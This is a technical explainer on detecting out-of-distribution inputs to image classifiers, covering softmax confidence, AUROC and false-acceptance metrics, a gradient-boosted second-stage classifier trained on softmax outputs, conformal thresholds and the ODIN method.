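# Detecting unfamiliar inputs with a gradient-boosted classifier trained on softmax outputs and labelled outliers

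## Unfamiliar inputs, softmax outputs and the measures used to score a detector

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than a machine-learning model's training data. It is needed because an ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of the classes it learned. A neural network trained to sort photographs into cats and dogs will label a picture of a plate of food "cat" or "dog", sometimes with a high probability, and nothing in its answer shows that the picture is unlike those it was trained on.

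The easiest remedies leave the network unchanged and add a check on its output. The simplest check compares one number with a cut-off. A more elaborate one uses a second-stage classifier, a small model that learns from labelled examples to distinguish the network's outputs on ordinary inputs from its outputs on unfamiliar ones. Diers and Pigorsch (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods*, built one from gradient-boosted decision trees (many small trees added together, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones). They used pictures of food as the unfamiliar inputs for training.

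### Inliers and outliers

The base network is the classifier already in service, and its weights stay frozen. An inlier is an input from the distribution the base network was trained on, such as a new photograph of a cat for the cat-and-dog network. An outlier is an input from a different distribution. It usually shows a class the network does not know, so every label the network can give it is wrong.

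In what follows, an outlier normally shows an unknown class. Usage varies on whether a picture of a known class can also be an outlier if it looks unusual. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which describes a widely used benchmark, counts a blurred picture of a dog as in-distribution because it still shows a dog. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) treats a dog in a raincoat as out-of-distribution because its appearance has changed, even though its class has not.

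Outliers also differ in how closely they resemble the inliers. A fox, an example from the same survey, is a near outlier for the cat-and-dog network because it looks much like a dog, while the plate of food is a far outlier. Benchmarks apply the distinction to whole datasets. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small pictures in ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck. For a network trained on it, Zhang and colleagues put other pictures of specific objects in the near group, and digits, textures and scenes in the far group. The thousand classes of ImageNet-1k, the standard large collection of photographs, are so varied that distance in meaning is hard to define, so they sorted the outlier datasets for ImageNet-1k by how well existing detectors performed on them. "Near" then means little more than "hard", and detectors are expected to do worse on that group.

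### Logits, softmax and the maximum softmax probability

The last layer of the base network computes one number per class, called a logit, which may be positive or negative and has no fixed scale. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of the $K$ classes into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The values $p_k$ are all positive and sum to one, and the list of them is called the softmax vector. For example, if a network has the classes cat, dog and rabbit, and a picture yields the logits 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1. These add up to 11.107, so the softmax vector is (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). If the logit for "cat" rises from 2 to 4 and the others stay the same, the vector becomes (0.936, 0.047, 0.017).

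The largest entry in the softmax output is the maximum softmax probability, loosely called the network's confidence. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed using it alone to detect outliers, with a low value suggesting an outlier. Across images, text and speech, they found that it tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs than for correctly classified familiar ones. It is still the baseline against which new methods are compared.

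The tendency has many exceptions. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute these partly to the exponential in the softmax, which turns a modest change in one logit into a large change in probability, as in the example above. When they fed random noise to a network that classifies handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%.

A deeper reason is that training on cats and dogs produces features that separate cats from dogs, and an airplane may happen to have some of them. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) use this case in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* to argue that the softmax vector expresses uncertainty about which label to choose, not uncertainty about whether the input belongs to any of the classes. For example, ImageNet photographs that contain several labelled objects produce low confidence although they are plainly inliers, while pictures of striped textures,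 which are outliers, produce confidence values indistinguishable from those of ordinary inliers.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that multiplying almost any input to a ReLU network by a larger and larger factor drives the softmax probability of one class towards 1, under a mild condition on the weights. ReLU networks are a very common type, built from units that pass positive values and set negative ones to zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and acts as a linear function within each. As the factor grows, the scaled input eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there, the gaps between the logits grow in proportion to the factor, which pushes the probability towards 1. Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem does not apply directly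 to photographs, but it removes any general reason to expect confidence to fade with distance from the training data.

### AUROC and false acceptance at 95%

Suppose a detector uses the maximum softmax probability as its score. Five inliers score 0.99, 0.97, 0.90, 0.88 and 0.71, and five outliers score 0.91, 0.78, 0.66, 0.52 and 0.45. These scores are enough to compute the two most common measures in the literature.

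| Outlier's score | Inliers with a higher score | Accepted at a threshold of 0.71 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 2 of 5 | yes |
| 0.78 | 4 of 5 | yes |
| 0.66 | 5 of 5 | no |
| 0.52 | 5 of 5 | no |
| 0.45 | 5 of 5 | no |

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a detector scores a randomly drawn outlier as more unusual than a randomly drawn inlier. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Here there are 25 pairs of one outlier and one inlier, and the outlier has the lower confidence in 21 of them, so the AUROC is 21/25, or 0.84. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high even when outliers receive high confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported an AUROC of 0.90 for the random noise that received 91% confidence, because most real digits received even higher confidence.

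False acceptance at 95% is the share of outliers that pass when a single threshold is set to let through at least 95% of the inliers. With only five inliers, all five must pass, so the threshold drops to 0.71 and two of the five outliers also pass, giving a false acceptance of 40%. Lower is better, and a detector that guesses at random accepts about 95% of the outliers.

The second measure is much more sensitive to the least confident inliers. If the least confident inlier had scored 0.50 instead of 0.71, the AUROC would fall from 0.84 to 0.76, while false acceptance would double to 80%. A detector can therefore have a respectable AUROC and still accept most outliers.

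Papers usually call this measure the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, or FPR at 95% TPR, but they differ on which class is positive. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts inliers as positive, which gives the definition above. Zhang and colleagues count outliers as positive, as does *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error. Its threshold is set to catch 95% of the anomalies, and it reports the share of normal inputs flagged by mistake. Under this second convention, catching every outlier in the toy set means flagging every input with a score up to 0.91, including three of the five inliers, so the result is 60% instead of 40%. The AUROC is the same under both conventions. From here on, inliers are the positive class, and all false acceptance figures give the share of outliers accepted.

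### Thresholds in use

A working system needs a threshold for accepting or refusing each input, and AUROC does not provide one, as Diers and Pigorsch point out. They set the threshold for the baseline at the 0.05 quantile of the inlier scores, the value that 95% of inliers exceed. This requires no outliers, but the threshold has to be set separately for each network. In their experiments it was 0.862 for cats and dogs, 0.738 for CIFAR-10, 0.408 for five classes of cassava leaf, 0.213 for the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 and 0.077 for 196 models of car. The cats-and-dogs system would therefore refuse an input with a confidence of 0.6, while the car system would accept it by a wide margin.

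The usefulness of a threshold also depends on how common outliers are, which is seldom known beforehand. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are outliers, a detector with a false acceptance rate of 40% flags 60 of them. It also flags 495 inliers, because the threshold is set so that 5% of inliers fail it. Only about one in nine flagged inputs is then an outlier. Neither measure accounts for the proportion of outliers, so this problem doesn't show up in the scores.

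### Two neighbouring tasks

Detecting outliers is a different task from detecting the network's own mistakes. A dog that the network labels "cat" is a misclassified inlier, while a plate of food is an outlier whatever its label. The maximum softmax probability responds to both, so it doesn't distinguish them well. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) measured this problem in 56 versions of one image network that differed only in their training. The maximum softmax probability separated correctly classified inliers from outliers with an AUROC of 0.91, but the AUROC fell to 0.68 when the inliers were misclassified. Low confidence is therefore, to a considerable extent, a sign of a difficult picture, whether inlier or outlier. A score called GRAM, computed from statistics of the activity inside the network, avoids this problem. It reached an AUROC of about 0.90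 against outliers whether or not the network had classified the inliers correctly, and was no better than guessing at finding mistakes.

One practical option is to use two scores, each with its own threshold. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) first apply an outlier score, then use confidence to decide whether to trust the label. Using two scores instead of one brought notable gains for outliers far from the training data, but only marginal gains for near ones.

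Calibration is different from the ability to detect outliers. A network is calibrated if its probabilities match its success rate, so that among all photographs given a confidence of 0.8, it labels four in five correctly. Calibration describes the probabilities on inliers as a group. If a collection had equal numbers of cats and dogs, a network that assigned 0.5 to each class for every photograph would be perfectly calibrated but could detect nothing. Real methods show a less extreme difference between calibration and detection. In *VOLTA* (2026), a comparison of ways to obtain calibrated networks, two methods detected CIFAR-100 pictures as outliers to CIFAR-10 with AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.86, compared with 0.80 for the proposed method, but their calibration was considerably worse.

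### How hard near outliers still are

Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, found very near outliers within ImageNet. They examined 2,597 pictures from its validation set that an earlier relabelling effort had not assigned to any of the thousand classes, and kept the 655 in which human annotators agreed on a definite object outside those classes. One shows a Denison barb, a fish originally labelled as an electric ray. They then ran 21 detectors, none of them trained on labelled outliers, on the outputs and internal features of EVA02-L, an image network that classifies about 91% of ImageNet correctly. The table gives the best result on three outlier sets, with the detector chosen separately for each figure.

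| Outlier set | False acceptance at 95% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Plant photographs (far) | 1.2% | 0.998 |
| NINCO, a hand-checked near set | 16.9% | 0.967 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | 0.842 |

The maximum softmax probability accepted 70.5% of the Fi-ImageNet-1k pictures. Ten years after it was proposed as a baseline, the best alternative still accepted 65%, an improvement of only 5.5 points. Even that 65% is optimistic, because the best of 21 detectors was chosen after seeing the results. With 655 pictures, the margin of error is below four points, so chance plays little part. But the people who first labelled ImageNet had already failed to catch these, so the pictures are among the harder inputs a deployed network would meet rather than typical ones.

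Near-outlier tests can also be hard because some of their outliers belong to classes the network was trained on. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared eleven older outlier sets with samples of the same sets from which annotators had removed every picture containing an ImageNet class. Average false acceptance was 22.6% on the original sets and 12.2% on the cleaned samples. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a worse case, in which a test used one of the network's training classes as the outliers. The detector's AUROC was 0.326, well below guessing, but rose to 0.911 when that class was left out of training.

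Fi-ImageNet-1k's manual checks avoid the first fault, and a further result indicates that its detectors lack information about which outliers to expect. Models that match pictures to text can compare an image with the names of things outside the thousand classes. With a list of plausible near misses written by a language model, the best of them still accepted 51.3% of the outliers. With the outliers' true names on the list, which no deployed system would have, false acceptance fell to 6.0%. The pictures were therefore distinguishable with that information, at least to a model with richer internal features than a softmax vector. Labelled training outliers are another way to supply such information.

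## How the second-stage classifier is trained and used

The procedure that Diers and Pigorsch published for gradient boosting has four steps:

1. Run the frozen base network on a validation set (inliers that the network did not learn from) and save the softmax vectors.
2. Run the same network on a dataset of outliers and save those softmax vectors as well.
3. Label the inlier vectors 0 and the outlier vectors 1, and fit a gradient-boosting classifier, or booster for short, to tell the two groups apart.
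4. Give the booster the softmax vector of each new input. It returns an estimated probability that the input is an outlier.

The booster takes softmax outputs as its input, not the pictures themselves. Its training table has one row per picture and one column per class, so a row holds two numbers for the cat-and-dog network and a hundred for CIFAR-100. The validation sets ranged from 1,629 pictures for the 196 models of car to 10,000 for each of the two CIFAR collections. The food pictures came from Food101, which covers 101 kinds of dish and has 60,600 training pictures and 15,150 validation pictures. Diers and Pigorsch do not say how many of these food pictures they used to train the booster. They also attach little importance to the choice of gradient boosting and consider many other classifiers suitable.

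### Why the inliers come from validation data

Networks usually do better on their training pictures than on new ones. *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2020) describes a CIFAR-100 network that labels 99.98% of its training pictures correctly but only 82.83% of its test pictures. If the booster's inliers came from that network's training pictures, nearly every inlier row would come from a correct and usually confident prediction. After deployment, the network would mislabel about one in six new inliers, often with lower confidence. Such softmax vectors would have appeared in the booster's training table almost only among the outliers, so the booster would flag many of these inliers.

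The same problem affects other models that learn from a classifier's outputs, such as calibrators, which are small models that correct a classifier's probabilities. According to *Probability calibration*, a page in the manual for the Python library scikit-learn, a calibrator fitted to outputs on the classifier's own training data gives probabilities too close to 0 and 1.

Membership inference attacks use a network's output to guess whether a particular picture was in its training data. *Provable Privacy Attacks on Trained Shallow Neural Networks* (2024) points out that popular attacks rely on the network's higher confidence on training examples. Many of them train a second classifier on the softmax vector, as Diers and Pigorsch do, but with different labels. A booster whose inliers all came from the training data could therefore separate them from the outliers partly by signs of membership,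 which won't help when the classifier is used on new inputs.

Rezaei and Liu tried such attacks on several networks. The last column averages the success rates on training and test pictures, so guessing gives 50%.

| Network and data | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3, ImageNet | 87.91% | 79.98% | 50.03% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 100.00% | 95.46% | 56.05% |
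| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 99.98% | 82.83% | 66.65% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 92.48% | 43.87% | 74.02% |

The harm from using training inliers thus depends on the network. On the ImageNet network, the attack did no better than guessing, and correctly classified pictures generally had similar outputs whether or not they came from the training data. Training inliers might do little harm if the network generalises well. But most networks already have a validation set, so there is no good reason to risk using training inliers.

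Even validation inliers slightly influenced the network's final weights, because Diers and Pigorsch used the validation loss to decide when to stop training. Inliers used for neither training nor stopping would be more independent of the network.

### Gradient boosting for two classes

Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, set out gradient boosting in its general form and derived the two-class version that applies here. The booster keeps a running total for each row $i$ of the table. This total, $F_i$, is the log-odds that the row is an outlier, and the logistic function converts it into a probability:

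$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-F_i}}$$

A log-odds of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5. Positive values favour "outlier" and negative values favour "inlier".

Every row starts with the same log-odds, which depends only on the numbers of outliers and inliers in the table:

$$F_0 = \log\frac{n_{\text{out}}}{n_{\text{in}}}$$

With equal numbers this is 0. The tutorial *Understanding Gradient Boosting Classifier* (Chen, 2024) always starts at 0, so the trees have to correct for any difference.

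Each round then adds one small tree. The round starts by computing the residuals, $r_i = y_i - p_i$, where $y_i$ is 1 for an outlier and 0 for an inlier. An outlier with an estimated probability of 0.3 has a residual of 0.7, and an inlier with the same estimate has a residual of −0.3. The booster minimises the log loss, which is $-\log p_i$ for an outlier and $-\log(1-p_i)$ for an inlier. It uses the residuals because each one is the negative slope of that loss with respect to $F_i$, and so gives the direction in which $F_i$ should move and how steeply the loss falls in that direction.

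Next, the algorithm grows a tree that uses the softmax vector to predict the residuals. Each split compares one entry of the vector with a threshold. The algorithm picks the entry and threshold that make the residuals within each side as similar as possible, measured by squared error.

Each leaf of the finished tree then needs a value $\gamma$ to add to the log-odds of all the rows in it. No closed formula gives the best value, so Friedman takes one step of Newton's method, which replaces the loss by a parabola and moves to its lowest point. For the rows in one leaf, adding $\gamma$ changes the total loss by approximately

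$$-\gamma \sum r_i + \frac{\gamma^2}{2} \sum p_i(1-p_i)$$

and this expression is smallest at

$$\gamma = \frac{\sum r_i}{\sum p_i(1-p_i)}$$

The numerator is large when the leaf contains many more outliers than the current probabilities imply. The denominator shrinks as the probabilities approach 0 or 1, where a given change in probability requires a larger change in the log-odds. Friedman's formula looks different because he labels the classes −1 and 1 and uses half the log-odds, but it describes the same step.

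The booster then adds only a fraction of the leaf value, $F_i \leftarrow F_i + \eta\gamma$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and recalculates the probabilities and residuals for the next round. A new input passes through all the trees, and its log-odds are $F_0$ plus $\eta$ times the sum of the leaf values it reaches.

Diers and Pigorsch kept scikit-learn's default settings, which *sklearn.ensemble.GradientBoostingClassifier* lists as 100 trees, a maximum depth of three and a learning rate of 0.1. At that depth, each tree has at most seven splits and eight leaves. Small learning rates require more trees but tend to give lower error on new data, according to scikit-learn's *Ensembles*.

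### One round worked by hand

Suppose the table has four inliers and four outliers, and its only column is the largest softmax entry. The inliers have values of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.60. The outliers have 0.55, 0.50, 0.45 and 0.88, so the last outlier received a confident label. The groups are equal in size, so every row starts with log-odds of 0, which is a 0.5 probability of being an outlier. The residual is 0.5 for each outlier and −0.5 for each inlier.

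Suppose the first tree has a single split at 0.7. Three outliers and one inlier fall below it, and their residuals sum to 1. Each row adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the denominator, which also totals 1, so the leaf value is +1. Three inliers and one outlier fall above the split, so the leaf value there is −1. The learning rate of 0.1 scales these values to +0.1 and −0.1, which moves the outlier probability from 0.5 to about 0.525 below the split and 0.475 above it.

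| Row | Largest entry | First residual | Leaf value | New probability | Next residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| inlier | 0.95 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.475 | −0.475 |
| inlier | 0.90 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.475 | −0.475 |
| outlier | 0.88 | +0.5 | −1 | 0.475 | +0.525 |
| inlier | 0.85 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.475 | −0.475 |
| inlier | 0.60 | −0.5 | +1 | 0.525 | −0.525 |
| outlier | 0.55 | +0.5 | +1 | 0.525 | +0.475 |
| outlier | 0.50 | +0.5 | +1 | 0.525 | +0.475 |
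| outlier | 0.45 | +0.5 | +1 | 0.525 | +0.475 |

The high-confidence outlier and the low-confidence inlier now have the largest residuals, so they have more influence on the next tree. If every later tree used the same split, the predicted outlier probability for rows below 0.7 would rise to 0.75 and stay there, because three of those four rows are outliers.

Using the squared-error rule, a real booster would split these rows at 0.575 rather than 0.7, leaving three outliers alone on one side. A tree of depth three could then separate all eight rows perfectly by adding splits at 0.865 and 0.89. It would treat any input with a confidence between those two values as a likely outlier because of a single picture. This kind of overfitting is rarer with thousands of rows, but it can still happen in confidence ranges where the table has few examples.

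One safeguard is a monotonic constraint, available in scikit-learn's faster, histogram-based booster, that prevents the outlier probability from rising as the largest softmax entry rises. But if that entry were the only input, the constrained booster would rank pictures in the same order as the maximum softmax probability, apart from ties. Any real improvement over this baseline must therefore come from the rest of the softmax vector.

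### Sorted and unsorted softmax vectors

The published procedure does not sort the softmax vector, so each column always belongs to the same class. This means trees need more tests to check some simple conditions, such as whether the largest entry is below 0.7. If the vector were sorted in descending order, a tree could check this with one test on the first column. In class order, it has to confirm that the entry for every class is below 0.7.

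Suppose a network has ten equally common classes, and every inlier has a softmax entry above 0.7 but no outlier does. If the vectors are sorted, one split on the largest entry separates inliers from outliers completely. If they are unsorted, a split on the "airplane" entry picks out only the airplanes, which are a tenth of the inliers. A tree of depth three can test at most three entries for any input, so it can pick out the inliers of three classes but leaves the other seven mixed with the outliers.

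Adding trees gets around the depth limit. Since the softmax entries sum to one, at most one can exceed 0.7, so ten single-split trees, one per class, can exactly reproduce a 0.7 threshold on the largest entry. This works well for ten classes, but more classes require more trees. A booster with 100 trees of depth three has at most 700 splits, which is fewer than four per class for the 196 car models. For the thousand classes of ImageNet-1k, at least 300 columns would never appear in any split.

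Unsorted vectors also leave less data for setting each threshold. The threshold for each model of car depends mainly on the validation pictures of that model, about eight on average, whereas with sorted vectors all 1,629 validation pictures of cars help set a single threshold on the largest entry. Diers and Pigorsch's booster nevertheless performed better on the car network than on the others, so its trees must have used more than low confidence.

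Sorting the probabilities removes information about which classes they belong to. A CIFAR-10 picture with its probability split between "cat" and "dog" is probably a difficult cat or dog, while an even split between "frog" and "truck" is stranger, yet the sorted vectors can be identical. But if the network happens to label many food pictures "frog", a booster trained on unsorted probabilities can learn to distrust that label, which may be useless for detecting outliers other than food. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, made the same comparison with distances to the classes instead of probabilities, and found that hiding the class greatly reduced the part of a detector's gain that was specific to one outlier dataset.

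With only two classes, the sorted softmax outputs contain no more information than the baseline uses, because the first entry is the maximum softmax probability and the second is one minus it. A booster trained on sorted cat-and-dog outputs could at best choose different cut-offs on that single number.

### Logits as an alternative input

The softmax removes information about the overall level of the logits. Adding a constant to every logit leaves the softmax vector unchanged, so the logits (2, 1, 0) and (12, 11, 10) both give (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). A booster can therefore use the overall level only if it receives logits instead of probabilities. The level may be informative, since outliers tend to produce different logits from inliers. A family of methods in pytorch-ood, a Python library of detectors, is based on this observation.

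Taking logarithms of the probabilities does not recover the overall level of the logits. The logarithm of $p_k$ is the logit $z_k$ minus a quantity that depends on all the logits and cannot be computed from the softmax vector. Taking logarithms also makes almost no difference to a tree because, as Friedman notes, trees use only the order of the values in each column, which a logarithm preserves. For example, a split at a probability of 0.7 becomes a split at −0.357.

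However, logits make confidence harder for a tree to test. With two classes, the larger probability is below 0.7 when the gap between the logits is below 0.847. A tree splits on one column at a time, so it cannot test this gap directly and needs many splits to approximate the diagonal boundary with a staircase. Adding the largest probability as an extra column lets the tree test confidence with a single split.

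| Input to the booster | Testing for a largest probability below 0.7 | Which class is involved | Overall level of the logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax in class order | one test per class | kept | lost |
| Sorted softmax | one test | hidden | lost |
| Logits in class order | a staircase over many columns | kept | kept |
| Sorted logits | a staircase, mostly over the first few columns | hidden | kept |

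Based on tree design alone, sorted logits plus the largest probability look like the best choice for a network with many classes and a small validation set. Keeping the outputs in class order is easier to justify when there are few classes and the training outliers closely resemble those expected in deployment.

### Correcting for the ratio of outliers to inliers

The booster's output depends on how many outliers its training table contains. Let $q_{\text{out}}(s)$ and $q_{\text{in}}(s)$ stand for how common a softmax vector $s$ is among outliers and among inliers. By Bayes' rule, a well-fitted booster's log-odds are approximately

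$$F(s) = \log\frac{q_{\text{out}}(s)}{q_{\text{in}}(s)} + \log\frac{n_{\text{out}}}{n_{\text{in}}}$$

The first term compares the vector with the two groups. The second is the log of the ratio of the two groups' sizes in the training table. It equals the booster's starting value and shifts every output by the same amount.

The shift can be large. If all 15,150 validation pictures of food went into the table, outliers would outnumber cars by 9.3 to 1, which adds 2.23 to the log-odds. A vector equally common among cars and food would then get an outlier probability of 0.90. For CIFAR-10, which has 10,000 validation pictures, a vector equally common in both groups would get 0.60. Diers and Pigorsch list thresholds for the rival methods but not for the booster. If they used the usual cut-off of 0.5, the booster was stricter for some networks than for others only because their validation sets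 were smaller.

To correct the output, subtract the log of the training ratio and add the log of the ratio expected in service:

$$F_{\text{corrected}} = F - \log\frac{n_{\text{out}}}{n_{\text{in}}} + \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the expected share of outliers. Suppose a booster trained on equal numbers of outliers and familiar inputs gives an input an outlier probability of 0.9, but only 1% of the inputs in service are outliers. The correction lowers the log-odds from 2.20 to −2.40, which gives a probability of 0.083. It assumes that the outliers in service resemble the training outliers and differ only in how common they are.

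Another option is to balance the table before training by weighting its rows. In the car example, giving each food picture a weight of 1,629/15,150, or about 0.11, makes the total weight of the two groups equal. Scikit-learn multiplies each row's contributions to the numerator and denominator of the leaf formula by that row's weight, so the trees themselves may change.

Subtracting a constant doesn't change the order of the scores, so the AUROC and false acceptance at 95% stay the same. The correction matters only to someone who reads the output as a probability or uses a fixed cut-off such as 0.5.

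### Setting the threshold on separate inliers

A threshold based on inlier scores makes the ratio irrelevant to the decision, but it must be set on inliers that were not used to fit the booster. The booster tends to give its training inliers lower outlier probabilities than new ones, so a threshold that flags 5% of the training inliers would flag more than 5% of new inliers. The earlier argument for using validation data therefore applies to the second model too. The simplest solution is to divide the validation set into one part for fitting the booster and another for setting the threshold.

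Conformal methods turn the second part into a guarantee. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) develops the approach for outlier detection, and *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) gives the rule in a convenient form. With $n$ separate inliers that have booster scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, a new input with score $s$ gets the p-value

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of } s_i \geq s}{n + 1}$$

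and the system flags the input if this is 0.05 or less. With 999 separate inliers, it flags an input when no more than 49 of them score at least as high. The reason this works is that a new inlier is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000 scores, so it has a 5% chance of being among the top 50. Trees give many inputs exactly the same score, and the rule counts ties in favour of acceptance, so the actual rate of false alarms can be lower than 5%.

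At least 19 separate inliers are needed, because with 18 the smallest possible p-value is 1/19, which is above 0.05. The car network has more than enough. If 1,000 of its 1,629 validation pictures are used to train the booster, 629 remain, and an input is flagged when at most 30 of those score at least as high as it does.

The guarantee covers new inliers from the same distribution. It does not limit how many outliers get through, so even a booster that scored at random would satisfy it. The guarantee also requires that the separate set contain only inliers, the usual assumption that *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) aims to relax. Stray outliers in that set would usually have high scores, which raise the threshold and let more outliers pass.

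### Practical gains and the choice of outliers

The method's main advantage is that it works with a network already in service. Outlier Exposure, a rival method, needs a special loss function during training, so it cannot be added to a finished network. ODIN, another rival, can be added, but it has to compute how to alter each picture to raise the network's confidence, then run the network again on the altered picture. The booster needs only the output of a single forward pass. With the default settings, it makes at most 300 comparisons, three in each of 100 trees, which is a negligible amount of computation compared with running an image network.

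The booster does not change the network's labels, so classification accuracy stays the same. Users may still notice that inliers flagged by mistake no longer get an answer. The booster does not need the network's weights or internal features, so it can work with a network on someone else's server if the server returns the probabilities of all classes, not just the winning label. If the owner retrains the network, the softmax vectors change, and the booster and its threshold need to be fitted again.

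A drawback is that someone has to choose the training outliers. Outlier detection has traditionally avoided labelled examples because past outliers may not resemble future ones. Diers and Pigorsch relied on earlier findings that networks trained on one arbitrary set of outliers also recognise others. They also fitted an Isolation Forest to the validation outputs alone, which required no outlier dataset. It splits the data at random and treats points that are quickly separated from the rest as outliers. On average, it was less accurate than the booster.

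They chose Food101 because it has no similarity to their other datasets. Many earlier papers used Tiny Images, a large collection that its creators have since withdrawn. However, Food101 and ImageNet-1k both have a pizza class, so a booster trained on all of Food101 for an ImageNet network would learn to reject some of that network's inliers.

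## The original image experiment of 2021

Diers and Pigorsch tested two of their own detectors on softmax outputs, first an Isolation Forest fitted only to inliers and then the gradient-boosted classifier trained on food pictures. They posted their results in August 2021 and revised them in January 2022. Over 30 pairings of a network with an unseen outlier dataset, the boosted classifier's average error was 0.14, compared with 0.25 for ODIN, the next best method. Most of that advantage comes from two of the five networks, and for one of them it depends largely on where the cut-offs were placed.

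### Networks and datasets

Diers and Pigorsch used EfficientNets, a family of image networks. They started with versions pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned one on each of five datasets. They used two more datasets only as outliers.

| Dataset | Content | Classes | Test pictures | Classification error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatsVsDogs | cats and dogs | 2 | 4,652 | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | small pictures of objects and animals | 10 | 10,000 | 3% |
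| CIFAR-100 | small pictures, more classes | 100 | 10,000 | 15% |
| Cars196 | models of car | 196 | 8,041 | 34% |
| Cassava | cassava leaves | 5 | 1,885 | 14% |
| Textures | surfaces and patterns | 47 | 5,640 | outliers only |
| SVHN | house numbers | 10 | 10,000 | outliers only |

The experiment tested each network on six sets of outliers: the test pictures of the other four networks, plus Textures and SVHN. All the training outliers came from Food101, so every score is from a held-out-dataset test, in which the test outliers belong to a dataset the detector wasn't trained on. However, the base networks had already been trained on some of the same subjects, because ImageNet contains many dogs and several kinds of car.

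Diers and Pigorsch trained the networks with label smoothing, which is meant to curb overconfidence. The usual training target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. As *Bag of Freebies for Training Object Detection Neural Networks* (2019) explains, a softmax output can approach 1 but never reach it, so ordinary training keeps pushing the logits apart. Label smoothing replaces the usual target with a weighted average of that target and equal probabilities for all classes. At the strength of 0.2 that Diers and Pigorsch used, the correct class has a target of 0.9 with two classes, 0.82 with ten and 0.801 with 196.

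Label smoothing may have put the baseline at a disadvantage. *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found that smoothing worsened outlier detection at every strength tried, and more so at higher strengths. One explanation it offers is that smoothing teaches the network to give flatter outputs on inliers, which makes them more like the outputs expected for outliers. Smoothing may not harm every kind of detector. *Label Smoothed Embedding Hypothesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that it helps a detector that measures distances between internal features instead of using the softmax. Diers and Pigorsch did not repeat their experiment without smoothing, so its effect on their comparison is unknown.

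### How ODIN works

The experiment compared the booster with four other methods. The baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel uses the maximum softmax probability. Outlier Exposure trains the network itself to give nearly equal probabilities to all classes on the food pictures. The other two methods were ODIN and the Isolation Forest.

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, introduced ODIN as an improvement on the baseline. It still uses the largest softmax entry as its score, but makes two changes first. The first is to divide all the logits by a temperature $T$:

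$$S_i(x;T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A high temperature flattens the probabilities and can change how inputs rank. For example, a network that classifies images as dogs, cats, cars or trucks might give a picture of a dog the logits 8, 7, 0 and 0, because dogs resemble cats and look nothing like vehicles. It might give an outlier the logits 5, 2.5, 2.5 and 2.5.

| Input | Logits | Score at $T=1$ | Score at $T=10$ |
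|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 8, 7, 0, 0 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| outlier | 5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

At the ordinary temperature of 1, the outlier looks more familiar than the dog, because the strong runner-up "cat" takes probability away from "dog". At a temperature of 10, the dog correctly looks more familiar. Liang and colleagues show that, at high temperatures, the score depends almost entirely on the average gap between the largest logit and the others. That gap is 5.67 for the dog and 2.5 for the outlier.

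The second change is to the picture. ODIN moves every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the score of the predicted class $\hat y$:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S_{\hat y}(x;T)\big)$$

To a first approximation, the nudge raises the logarithm of the score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. Liang and colleagues observed that inliers tend to have larger gradients than outliers with the same score, so the nudge raises inliers' scores more and widens the gap between the two groups.

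In their tests with a CIFAR-10 network and cropped ImageNet pictures as outliers, false acceptance at 95% fell from 34.7% to 4.3%. But they chose $T$ and $\varepsilon$ using 1,000 pictures from the same outlier dataset they tested on. When they tuned on a different dataset, the results usually changed little, though in one case false acceptance rose from 7.5% to 14.9%.

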